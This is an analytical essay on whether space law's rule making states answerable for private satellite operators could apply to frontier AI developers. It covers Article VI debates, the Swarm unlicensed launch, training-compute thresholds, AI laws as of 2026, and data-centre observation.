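# Where the space-law precedent fails for frontier AI developers

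## How space law makes a state answerable for a private satellite company

Space law is the set of treaties, national statutes and radio regulations that govern rockets, satellites and other activity beyond the atmosphere. Its core is a group of United Nations treaties from the 1960s and 1970s that make a state answerable to other states for what private companies under its authority do in space. Such a rule is rare elsewhere in international law. If a satellite belonging to a Californian company fell on a house in Canada, the Canadian government could claim compensation from the United States government. Some people propose the same rule for the companies that build the most capable AI systems, so that the United States, for instance, would answer to other countries for harm an American company's model caused there. Whether the analogy holds depends on how the space rules work and which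 facts about satellites they rely on.

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Training is a very large computation that produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who has that file and suitable computers can run the model. Developers mostly sell access to their models over the internet, and customers increasingly use them as AI agents, which take actions on computers and networks to complete a task. A developer's home state is the state under whose law the company exists and which can license it or give it orders.

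### Responsibility and supervision

The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967 and entered into force that October. Article VI makes a state internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a non-governmental entity carries them out, and for ensuring that they conform to the treaty (United Nations, 2002). The "appropriate" state must also authorize and continually supervise the activities of non-governmental entities. The treaty doesn't define "national activities" or the "appropriate" state, and lawyers have argued about both ever since.

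A state is "responsible", in the narrow sense used here, when conduct that counts as its own breaks an obligation it owes to other states. It must then end the breach and make reparation. Space lawyers use a separate term, "liability", for the duty to pay for an accident in which nobody broke a rule.

The wording of Article VI came out of a Cold War bargain. In September 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should carry out space activities, while the United States wanted its companies to be able to take part. A British draft, which gave states equal rights "for themselves and for their nationals", opened the way to a compromise (Capurso, 2024, *Private Space Activities*). Private companies could go to space, but states would have to authorize and supervise them and bear international responsibility for them. The UN General Assembly adopted that formula in a 1963 declaration, and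 the treaty repeats it almost word for word.

By 1966 little disagreement remained over Article VI. *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025), by the law professor Jack Wright Nelson in Völkerrechtsblog, quotes two NASA lawyers of the time who recalled that the article followed the Soviet draft nearly word for word. The American delegate asked only to replace "nongovernmental bodies corporate" with "nongovernmental entities", and discussion of the first two sentences ended there. Two Soviet lawyers later explained that, in their side's view, each country could decide whether to let businesses into space, but other countries should have to deal only with its government.

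The bargain relied on officials knowing more than any company they supervised. Frans von der Dunk points out in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* that they could expect to in the 1960s, when only a few states had the technology to reach space. He doubts that this is still true now that large American operators hire so many of the best engineers.

### Liability for damage

Under Article VII of the treaty and the Liability Convention of 1972, the "launching State" pays for damage. A state qualifies if it launches the object or procures the launch, or if the launch takes place from its territory or facility. Several states can qualify at once, and they are then jointly and severally liable, so the victim's state can demand the whole sum from any one of them and leave them to divide it afterwards.

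Liability is absolute for damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. The claimant has to show the damage and whose object caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Von der Dunk explains this strictness by noting that a country hit by falling debris may lack the technology to work out what went wrong aboard, and that people thought of spaceflight as close to an ultra-hazardous activity. When one country's satellite damages another's in orbit, the launching State pays only if it, or persons for whom it is responsible, were at fault. Both countries are spacefaring, so neither needs special protection. But the convention does not define fault, and von der Dunk notes that there are no specific technical standards for judging an operator.

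The convention has limits that matter for any comparison with software. It defines "damage" as death, injury, impaired health, or loss of or damage to property, which does not obviously cover stolen information. The launching state's own nationals cannot claim under it. Claims go from state to state through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage or of the date on which the claimant identified the liable state, and the victim need not first sue in the other country's courts. If a year of negotiation fails, either side can have a three-member Claims Commission set up, but its award is only a recommendation unless both sides agreed beforehand to be bound. Clyde & Co's *Space law at a crossroads* (2026) describes the treaties' procedures for resolving disputes as limited and untested, so the regime is stronger at assigning liability clearly than at securing payment.

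### Registration

Space law also requires states to register satellites, so that each one can be traced to a state. Under Article VIII, the state that carries an object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space. The Registration Convention, which entered into force in 1976, obliges a launching State to keep such a registry and to report each object to the UN Secretary-General. The report includes the names of the launching States, a designator or registration number, the date and place of launch, the object's general function, and its basic orbit (the time it takes to complete one revolution, its tilt from the equator, and its highest and lowest points). Anyone may consult the UN register. If an object has several launching States, they must agree which of them will register it.

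Satellites sometimes change countries. Capurso describes the French satellite Spot-7, which went up on an Indian rocket in June 2014 and was registered by France. That December, Airbus handed it to Azerbaijan's space agency, along with a control centre in Azerbaijan and local engineers to run it. Azerbaijan renamed it Azersky and registered it, and France removed it from its own register. Azerbaijan's notice to the UN dates from October 2015, and the UN document recording the French removal dates from August 2017. Despite these delays, there was only one satellite to track, and the records show where it went. The original launching States remain liable after a transfer because it does not undo the launch. Denmark, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg therefore want the receiving state to agree to take over the cost of any damage before they let a satellite go.

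### One company's path through the rules

Suppose a company in Colorado wants to launch twenty small satellites to photograph farmland. It has no rocket, so it buys places on an American one. The rocket's operator needs a launch licence from the Federal Aviation Administration. The Colorado company needs a radio licence from the Federal Communications Commission, since it cannot steer the satellites or retrieve pictures without radio. Because the satellites observe the Earth, it also needs a remote-sensing licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. SpaceNexus' *The Outer Space Treaty* traces all three kinds of licence to the United States' international responsibility for its nationals in space.

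The frequencies need a second, international step. The members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, meet about every four years to allocate bands of the radio spectrum to types of service. A state requests particular frequencies within those bands, and other states with earlier rights can object if they expect interference. The Colorado company cannot make this request itself, so the United States files it on the company's behalf, acting as the "notifying administration" in ITU terms, and then assigns the frequencies to the company. Once the ITU enters them in its master register, they are legally protected against interference, though enforcement of the radio rules is weak.

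A federal statute makes the licensed operator accept liability to third parties and insure against it, up to a limit. If a foreign government collects compensation from the United States, the same limit caps what the operator must repay. Clyde & Co lists other ways states shift the risk back to operators, including indemnities and cross-waivers, in which the participants in a launch promise not to sue one another. After the launch, the United States enters each satellite in its registry and sends the details to the UN.

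If one of the twenty later falls on a barn in Saskatchewan, Canada does not have to prove that anyone in Colorado was at fault. It presents its claim to the United States, which recovers what it can from the operator's insurance. If the satellite instead hits a Japanese satellite in orbit, Japan has to prove fault. If the same company had bought its launch from India, India would be a launching State because the rocket left from its territory, but it is unsettled whether a private purchase also makes the buyer's country a state that "procures" a launch. Capurso reports that the United Kingdom did not regard itself as a launching State for satellites that the British-based company Inmarsat procured. The Philippines, by contrast, registered a satellite that a Philippine company had launched from China, but did not make clear whether it considered itself a launching State.

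So the company has to deal with its government several times before anything happens in space, and an official can refuse permission each time. The system has failed at least once, when an American company called Swarm got satellites into orbit without a licence.

### The ordinary rule for private companies

Most industries work under a much weaker rule. The International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies international law, set it out in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which cover when conduct is attributed to a state, or legally treated as the state's own. The acts of ministries, armies and courts count as the state's own, and so do those of bodies that exercise governmental authority. A private company's acts count only if state organs instructed them, the state directed or controlled them, or the state later adopted them as its own. Capurso illustrates the rule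 with the Dutch hooligans who damaged a Bernini fountain in Rome in 2015. Italians asked the Dutch ambassador for compensation, but the Netherlands condemned the vandalism and had no duty to pay.

A state still owes due diligence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Later treaties and judgments have turned this into a general duty to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm. A state that licensed carefully, inspected and acted on warnings has met this duty, even if the harm happens anyway.

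How much effort counts as reasonable depends on the danger. In its separate 2001 articles on hazardous activities that threaten harm across borders, the Commission explained that ultra-hazardous activities call for much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement, that governments must keep up with technological change, and that richer states with developed institutions must do more than poor ones. By that standard, the home state of a frontier AI developer, usually a rich one, could already have extensive duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument from human rights law, that states have an obligation to regulate AI. It focuses on states partly because private developers have no direct duties under that law.

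The due diligence standard has a weakness when applied to new technology. Capurso notes that one benchmark for a state's diligence is what other states do in similar circumstances. If few states supervise an activity closely, a victim will struggle to show that a lax state failed to exercise due diligence.

### Two readings of Article VI

On the usual view Article VI replaces this ordinary rule for space. A minority of lawyers think that it mostly restates it.

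Bin Cheng, the most influential writer on Article VI, held that it makes a company's breach of space law the state's own breach. *Interpretation as Creation* (Stotler, 2025) explains his reasoning. Many treaties oblige states to "ensure" that private parties comply, which normally creates only a duty of due diligence. Article VI contains such a clause, but the word "and" joins it to another clause that makes states responsible for national activities, expressly including those of non-governmental entities. Cheng concluded that this other clause must add something, because mentioning non-governmental entities would be superfluous if "national activities" covered only conduct that the ordinary rules already attribute to the state. He therefore took the phrase to cover roughly everything in space that a state has legal authority to control, unless another state has a better claim to control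 it.

In a 2010 book, the Canadian diplomat Curtis Schmeichel applied the standard rules of treaty interpretation and reached the opposite result. He argued that "national activities" means activities of the nation, since the treaty refers to a state's "nationals" where it means private persons, as in Article IX. He also argued that a treaty laying down basic principles is unlikely to depart dramatically from general law, and noted that the drafting records barely discuss the sentence said to do so. On his account, the state is answerable for a private operator only where the ordinary attribution rules would already make it so, although it must still authorize and supervise the operator's activities.

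Capurso reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He accepts that private satellites are national activities, but reads the state's responsibility for them as a duty of due diligence. He argues that if a state answered for its companies however diligent it had been, the treaty would not need to oblige it to authorize and supervise them. He compares the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which states have a "responsibility to ensure" that private work on the international seabed follows the rules. In 2011 the convention's tribunal held that this was a duty of conduct, which a state can satisfy even when the contractor breaks the rules. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the seabed provision lacks the separate clause on which Cheng based his case. A duty to supervise would also still be useful if states were directly responsible, since it lets other states complain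 about lax supervision before anything has gone wrong.

Most scholars agree with Cheng. Stotler also finds support for him in state practice. The Moon Agreement of 1979 refers to non-governmental entities under a state's jurisdiction, and national space laws apply very broadly, with New Zealand's covering even launches overseas. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because states that had only a duty to supervise would also pass broad licensing laws.

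In many cases, the choice between Cheng's and Capurso's readings makes no difference. Nelson points out in a Völkerrechtsblog post that no state may authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the state itself, and that a state which fails to notice a forbidden activity can be accused of failing to supervise. The readings differ when a company breaks a rule despite a sound licence and competent supervision. Capurso imagines an operator that parks its satellite in an orbital slot other than the one its state assigned, and so blocks another country's launch. On Cheng's reading, the operator's home state has committed the breach, while on Capurso's it has done nothing wrong unless it supervised poorly. This case matters most for AI, because a model may do something that neither the developer nor a diligent regulator expected. Copying Article VI in Cheng's sense would give the injured state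 a claim it does not now have. Copying it in Capurso's narrower sense would add a firm duty to license and supervise, but otherwise leave the state's obligations roughly as they are under existing due diligence rules. The disagreement does not affect the Liability Convention, under which a launching State pays for damage on the ground however well it supervised.

Capurso's further claim that due diligence gives governments a better incentive to supervise companies seems wrong. Capurso reasons that good supervision excuses a state under due diligence, but gains it nothing if it is responsible in any event. However, a government that must answer for every breach has an obvious reason to want fewer of them. Direct responsibility may even make officials too cautious. Stotler thinks it explains why the United States was slow to authorize new activities such as mining in space.

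Direct responsibility also has stranger side effects. If a company's conduct counts as the state's, it may also count as state practice, which helps form customary international law. The legal scholar M. J. Durkee calls this attributed lawmaking, and it would let the first companies to arrive help write the rules. Direct responsibility also complicates neutrality. A country does not normally lose its neutral status when one of its companies sells services to one side in a war, but Gutzman argues that selling services from space puts that status at risk, because Article VI attributes the company's acts to the state. Starlink's support for Ukraine has made this a practical question. An AI treaty with the same rule would raise it for every developer whose models an army uses.

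### The treaty as a model for AI

The best-known proposal to learn from the treaty, Verity Harding's *Lessons from history* (2020), draws on how the treaty came about and the kind of text it was, rather than on its rule about state responsibility. Harding was then a Cambridge fellow who also worked at the AI company DeepMind. Political leaders had pushed for the treaty, and rival superpowers agreed on a short list of general principles in a dangerous decade, before anyone had walked on the Moon and without trying to foresee every problem. Harding thought the text's narrowness was a strength because it gave later agreements a foundation. Quartz, reporting on the idea, added that the treaty's flat prohibitions, such as the one on military bases on the Moon, compare well with the vague AI principles that governments had adopted by then.

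Article VI plays no part in this. Harding counts private business among the treaty's gaps, and writes that the abilities of companies such as SpaceX "are not accounted for". She is right that the drafters did not foresee cheap commercial spaceflight. But they had argued about private companies since 1962, and the rule they settled on, Article VI, bears more directly on private AI developers than any other part of the treaty.

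Critics of the analogy have mostly answered Harding's version of it. Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation told Quartz that fixed rules go out of date, so AI would also need a body able to revise them, and that businesses already use algorithms everywhere, which was not true of rockets in the 1960s. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) reviews Harding's later book, *AI Needs You* (2024), which calls AI a new frontier and a "blank sheet" for global norms. Chesterman thinks that description is exaggerated, and he finds space a curious example of public control because private interests, above all Elon Musk's, now drive it. His objection weakens Harding's hopes for public leadership more than it weakens Article VI, whose purpose is to keep a state answerable when the operator is private. It also strengthens von der Dunk's worry about expertise. Chesterman cites a count showing that companies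 released all but three of the significant machine-learning models of 2022, so a government supervising frontier developers would start well behind them in expertise.

EU Cyber Direct's *Could Cyber Diplomacy Learn From Outer Space?* gave four reasons for caution in applying the treaty's lessons to cyberspace: leaders fear cyber threats less than they feared nuclear weapons in orbit, two governments can no longer set the agenda, every country uses the technology and wants a say, and the technology keeps changing during negotiations. Most of this applies to AI, though fear of AI has grown a good deal. These are reasons why states might not sign such a treaty. If they did sign, whether a rule of state answerability worked would depend on the objects and activities it had to govern.

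### Five assumptions

The space rules rest on five assumptions about satellites. No treaty lists them, but each mechanism above depends on at least one.

1. The activity passes a point where a state can refuse it. A satellite needs a rocket, a launch site and radio frequencies, and a government can withhold permission for each before the satellite can do any harm.

2. The licensed thing is countable and stays single. A registry has one entry per object. When Spot-7 became Azersky, no second Spot-7 stayed behind in France.

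3. Other states can identify one home state. There may be several launching States, and the private purchase of a foreign launch blurs the picture, but the states involved must choose one of their number to register the object, and the candidates are few and known.

4. The operator can still stop it. "Continuing supervision" would mean little if a government could only watch. Operators steer satellites by radio from the ground, so a state with authority over the people at the controls can order them to change an orbit or switch off a transmitter. A satellite that has died in orbit is the exception.

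5. Harm leaves evidence that others can trace. Absolute liability relieves the victim of proving carelessness, but the victim must still show whose object did the damage. Wreckage, known orbits and a public register make that feasible for satellites. A state that cannot name the launching State has nobody to whom it can present a claim.

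## Swarm's unlicensed satellites and the licensing of AI training

In January 2018 a Californian start-up, Swarm Technologies, put four satellites into orbit a month after the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) refused to license them. IEEE Spectrum, the engineering magazine that broke the story, described this as the first illegal launch of satellites. The launch showed that a state relies on people outside the regulator to enforce its refusal to license a satellite, as it would if it refused to license the training of an AI model.

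### The refusal, the launch and the settlement

Swarm planned to sell cheap messaging for sensors in places without mobile coverage. In April 2017 it applied for an experimental licence to fly four satellites, which it called SpaceBEEs, and to operate two ground stations. Each satellite measured 10 by 10 by 2.8 centimetres, a quarter the size of a standard one-unit cubesat, and the four together weighed 1.27 kilograms.

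The FCC refused Swarm's application because the satellites were only 2.8 centimetres thick. *Launch of “SpaceBEEs” Unauthorized, FCC Tells California Technology Developer*, a report by the American amateur-radio association ARRL, quotes the FCC's letter of December 2017. In it, Anthony Serafini, who ran the agency's experimental licensing, explained that the US military's Space Surveillance Network did not routinely detect objects so thin. Swarm had proposed radar reflectors, but they helped only with the small part of the network that used one radio band. Other operators would therefore find it harder to predict and avoid collisions with a SpaceBEE.

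Swarm launched anyway, on 12 January 2018, aboard an Indian rocket with several dozen other small satellites. For more than a week the SpaceBEEs exchanged signals with ground equipment in Georgia, according to ARRL's *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case* (2019). The launch documents did not name the satellites' operator. But Howell (2018) points out in *Four Cubesats Snuck into Orbit Without Regulatory Approval, FCC Says* that the satellites they described matched those in Swarm's rejected application, which had named the same rocket.

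The FCC took about eight weeks to react. Four days before the launch, Swarm had applied to fly a different set of satellites, and in February the FCC approved the application, unaware that the rejected ones were already in orbit. Flick, Cohen and Kessler (2019) give this sequence in *FCC Enforcement Monitor*, based on the settlement papers. On 7 March, *STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside* (Serafini, 2018), a two-sentence email, suspended the new permission while the FCC considered whether Swarm was fit to hold a licence. The story became public two days later.

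The case ended that December with the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018), an order approving a settlement. Swarm admitted the violations, accepted a five-year compliance plan and agreed to pay $900,000. The commissioners noted that the company had admitted the launch only after the FCC discovered it. Investigators had also found unlicensed radio tests, some of them with weather balloons. One commissioner thought the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*), although his colleagues had already rejected the amount FCC staff first negotiated and asked for more. He expected the bad press to have a greater effect.

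### Why the FCC could punish Swarm but not stop it

Swarm's need for further licences probably mattered more than either the fine or the press coverage. Its commercial network called for 150 satellites in orbit at once, and because small satellites in low orbits soon fall back and burn up, the company expected to launch 506 over a fifteen-year licence. It could do none of this without the FCC's approval. IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm Asks FCC for Permission to Have Its Rogue Satellites Phone Home* reported that Swarm missed a rocket it had meant to use during the investigation, when it urgently needed a working demonstration to show investors and customers. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion, Order and Authorization* (2019) licensed the network in October 2019, for satellites that were also 2.8 centimetres thick.

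By then there was some evidence that thin satellites were easier to track than Serafini had feared. Swarm Technologies told the FCC in its *Narrative Exhibit* (2018), filed that June, that the Space Surveillance Network had tracked all four SpaceBEEs "by normal means" and without gaps. Swarm had an interest in saying so, but IEEE Spectrum found live entries for all four in the military's catalogue. Radar detects an object whether or not its owner cooperates, so Swarm could not have hidden the satellites by keeping quiet about them.

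The FCC also kept some control over the SpaceBEEs after the launch. The satellites had no engines, so nobody could bring them down, and Swarm calculated that they would stay up for four and a half to five years. But the company could switch their transmitters off from the ground. In August 2018 the FCC (2018) gave it temporary permission to turn the transmitters on, only to collect data on where the satellites were.

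The check before launch failed. Only about a dozen countries have ever put a satellite into orbit on their own rockets, so Swarm had few places to launch from. It booked its launch through Spaceflight Industries, an American broker that arranges places for small satellites on other people's rockets and left customers to get their own approvals. Spaceflight's president, Curt Blake, told reporters that he had assumed nobody would launch without them, and later that Swarm had misrepresented its status. The FCC had authority over Swarm and its radios but not over the Indian government's rocket, and the people loading that rocket did not ask to see an American licence.

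The fix was simple. In April 2018 the FCC warned launch companies that they might have to remove unlicensed satellites from a rocket, even if that disrupted the launch. *FCC Issues Warning in Wake of Swarm's Unauthorized Launch* (Henry, 2018) reports that the agency also told them to be wary of customers who sought another country's approval late in the preparations. Blake said that his company would never again load an unlicensed satellite. Once the few firms that control access to rockets ask for proof of a license, an FCC refusal can also keep a satellite off a rocket in India.

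The case also shows how the two readings of Article VI set out earlier differ. If a SpaceBEE had struck a Japanese satellite, then on Cheng's reading the United States would be responsible for any breach of the treaty by Swarm as its own. On Capurso's reading, the United States could argue that the FCC had refused permission, and Japan could reply that the FCC then overlooked the launch for eight weeks even though its files named the rocket. If Swarm's private purchase of the Indian launch made the United States a launching State, the refusal would be no defence to a claim for the damage itself, which would depend on whether Swarm was at fault. The United States evidently sees a need to account for the case abroad, since it included the settlement in an FCC presentation to the UN subcommittee on space law in 2024.

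### Two different checkpoints

A satellite launch is hard to hide, and it comes just before the satellite can do any harm. In AI development, the step that is hard to hide comes earlier than the step that makes harm possible. Training a frontier model occupies an enormous computing facility for weeks or months, but the model does no damage until someone runs it. The danger begins when the developer releases the model or uses it as an agent inside the company, which requires only a network connection. A training licence would therefore cover a step that officials can observe, as they can a launch, but a release licence would be closer to a launch licence in the harm it lets them prevent.

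Most laws on frontier AI use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models they cover. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before training starts, when no one can yet test the model.

The usual estimate needs two figures. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model weights. The other is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backward to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. So:

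operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, which Meta trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and below the 10^26 that American laws use. A model with a trillion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need 1.8 × 10^26 operations and exceed both thresholds.

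A model's design can change the result considerably. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. The formula counts only those 37 billion, so with 14.8 trillion training tokens the total is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3 still competed with the best American models of its time. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards the model for succeeding at practice tasks. A developer that uses as much compute for this stage as for the original training doubles the model's total compute.

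A number of operations can be converted into chips, time and money. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, though large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that in practice. At this rate, 16,000 chips perform 10^25 operations in eighteen days and 10^26 in six months. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, reaching the lower threshold costs about $14 million in computing and reaching the higher one about $140 million.

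A regulator gets the parameter and token counts from the developer, because the leading American companies no longer publish them. The sharpest contrast with Swarm is that the US military catalogued the SpaceBEEs regardless of what Swarm reported, while no outside instrument counts the operations in a training run.

### What the law required in December 2026

The main rules on both sides of the Atlantic differ in their thresholds and legal force, but all call for information or precautions.

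| Rule | Status | Models covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Above 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report planned and current training, protection of the weights and results of safety tests |
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for these models apply since August 2025 | Above 10^25 | Notify the European Commission; test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
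| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26, with most duties only for companies with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Close to California's definition | Similar to California's, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | In force, voluntary | Set by an unpublished framework | Give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release |

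None of these lets a government refuse a training run. The revoked order of 2023 came closest to a launch filing, since companies had to report training they were still planning. It also covered owners of very large computing clusters (able to perform 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre), whatever they used them for. But the order gave officials no power to forbid a planned run they disliked.

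Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that a model will reach it. Companies plan training runs that large long in advance, so the Commission can learn of one before it starts, but it cannot forbid it. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and the Commission's strongest powers, to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, apply only to models already on the market.

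California's law requires disclosure and incident reporting. Companies with at least $500 million in revenue face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, about what Swarm paid. O'Rielly doubted that $900,000 would deter a start-up, and there is more reason to doubt that a similar sum would deter companies this large. A Californian developer also doesn't need the state's permission for its next model, as Swarm needed the FCC's for its next satellites.

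Current US practice is harder to classify. Under the June 2026 order, the government asks companies to let it examine frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). CBS News reported in September that the White House had completed the testing framework in August but had not published it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). When a second order and an industry accord followed at the end of that month, the vice president was still praising cooperation with AI companies as an alternative to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

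Some close observers nevertheless regard the system as licensing in practice. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, uses the phrase "de facto" licensing and notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, treat approval before release as the administration's existing approach, and report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Companies may well comply as if the system were mandatory. But for other countries, an unpublished and formally voluntary arrangement is a poor substitute for a licence, because a foreign government could not find out what the United States had promised to check and so could not complain if the checks weren't done.

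Congress is considering real licensing. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. By early December there were three more proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to stop dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is less prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

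The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would apply earlier in a model's development. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models even before the companies used them internally, according to Hashim and colleagues. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could also require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so this clause could let the centre hold back a training run. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately.

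The Ban Superintelligence Act is the proposal closest to a launch licence. Senator Bernie Sanders and two House Democrats want a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI. The department would have complete access to developers' data centres, and the worst offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. The head of the department could revise the definition of "advanced" as the technology changed (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). In November, it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support the bill.

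China already requires checks at release. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register if those services can influence public opinion. The rules exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so training a model does not by itself trigger these requirements either.

### What states can see from outside

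No legal power to refuse training exists, but such a power could be workable. Frontier training needs very large numbers of specialized chips, along with the electricity and buildings to run them, and all of these are easier to detect than a satellite the size of a sandwich.

Outsiders can learn a lot about a large AI data centre from commercial satellite images. *Huawei Horinger* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, uses them to follow Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, building by building. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023. Epoch's analysts judged that the first building was running by June 2025, partly because the images showed coloured traces of motion around the cooling fans. They identified another as operational in May 2026 from its fans and the cars parked in front. By August the site had the computing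 power of about 81,000 H100 chips, drew up to 170 megawatts for its computers and had cost an estimated $6.4 billion.

Buildings on the site took about two years to go from the start of the outer shell to full operation, while Swarm's satellites went from first application to orbit in nine months. A government that wanted to stop a frontier developer from building a new site would have far more warning than the FCC had, and the site would be much larger than Swarm's satellites.

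Horinger is small by American standards. In a companion analysis that November, Epoch estimated that it had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the power of more than a million H100s. Epoch also reports that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so frontier AI development has been moving into buildings that are increasingly hard to overlook.

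Few governments have sites for frontier training on their territory. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gathered public data on more than 500 machines, found about three quarters of their combined performance in the United States and 15% in China. The count omits secret machines, and newer sites may have shifted the shares. Even so, two governments appear to have authority over most of the computing power that frontier training needs, while a dozen or so states have rockets.

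The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, lacks advanced memory. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will produce for it in 2028, its output that year would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

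Governments already use this bottleneck. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced AI chips to China, and a refused export licence is the closest thing in current practice to a refused launch. But these controls restrain foreign developers and leave American companies free to train what they like. Some chips also get past the controls. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a company named Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing about it.

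The Swarm affair suggests that a government could enforce a training licence through the owners of visible data centres. Developers often train on other companies' hardware. Epoch AI, for instance, lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the older Colossus 1 site and Anthropic as its user. The owner of such a site has a role like that of Spaceflight Industries in Swarm's launch, and a law could forbid it to run a training job above a certain size unless the customer showed a licence. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a milder rule, which would have required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those training large models. The department had not made the rule final when Trump revoked the order behind it.

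Asking the site owner would matter because buildings and training runs do not correspond one to one. A launch licence covers a particular rocket and its cargo, but permission to build a data centre is given once, and its chips can then train successive models or answer customers' questions. Epoch could tell from moving cooling fans that Horinger was operating, but not what it was being used for. To license individual runs, a government would need records from the site's operator, inspectors who could check them, or chips that reported their own use.

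Physical concentration is a good reason to think a state could stop frontier training. If the United States required permission for the largest training runs on its territory, it could probably enforce the rule. It would have the same hold over developers as the FCC had over Swarm, because a company that wants to stay at the frontier must keep training new models and so would keep needing permission. But a group that needed only one dangerous model would have less to lose from being caught afterwards.

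### What a licence for large runs would miss

The harder problem is that a limit on large training runs may not keep covering the capabilities it was meant to control. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At the central rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Rockets have become cheaper too, but the energy needed to reach orbit has not fallen at anything like that rate.

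Hardware growth has put a threshold of 10^26 operations, which hardly any model had crossed in 2023, within reach of a site with a fourteenth of the leader's capacity. At the 40% rate used above, Horinger could complete a run of that size in about five weeks and Colossus 2 in two and a half days. In three months, Colossus 2 could perform more than 3 × 10^27 operations. If lawmakers leave the threshold alone, more and more developers will need a licence. If they raise it to follow the frontier, they will exempt models as capable as those that worried them at the start. The Ban Superintelligence Act would leave that choice to an official, who would have to make it repeatedly.

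Models also gain some abilities after the main training run. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples and giving a model tools. Most of them improved results on the relevant tests by as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its 10^26-operation threshold, which helps when a developer uses a lot of compute on them but not much when a large improvement takes very little.

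A small model can also learn from a large model's answers, a process called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained existing small models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1, which gave them much of R1's skill in mathematics and programming. Distillation uses so little compute that it would fall below any threshold aimed at frontier training. Requiring a licence for R1 would still have affected the small models, since they depended on it, but only until R1's answers became available.

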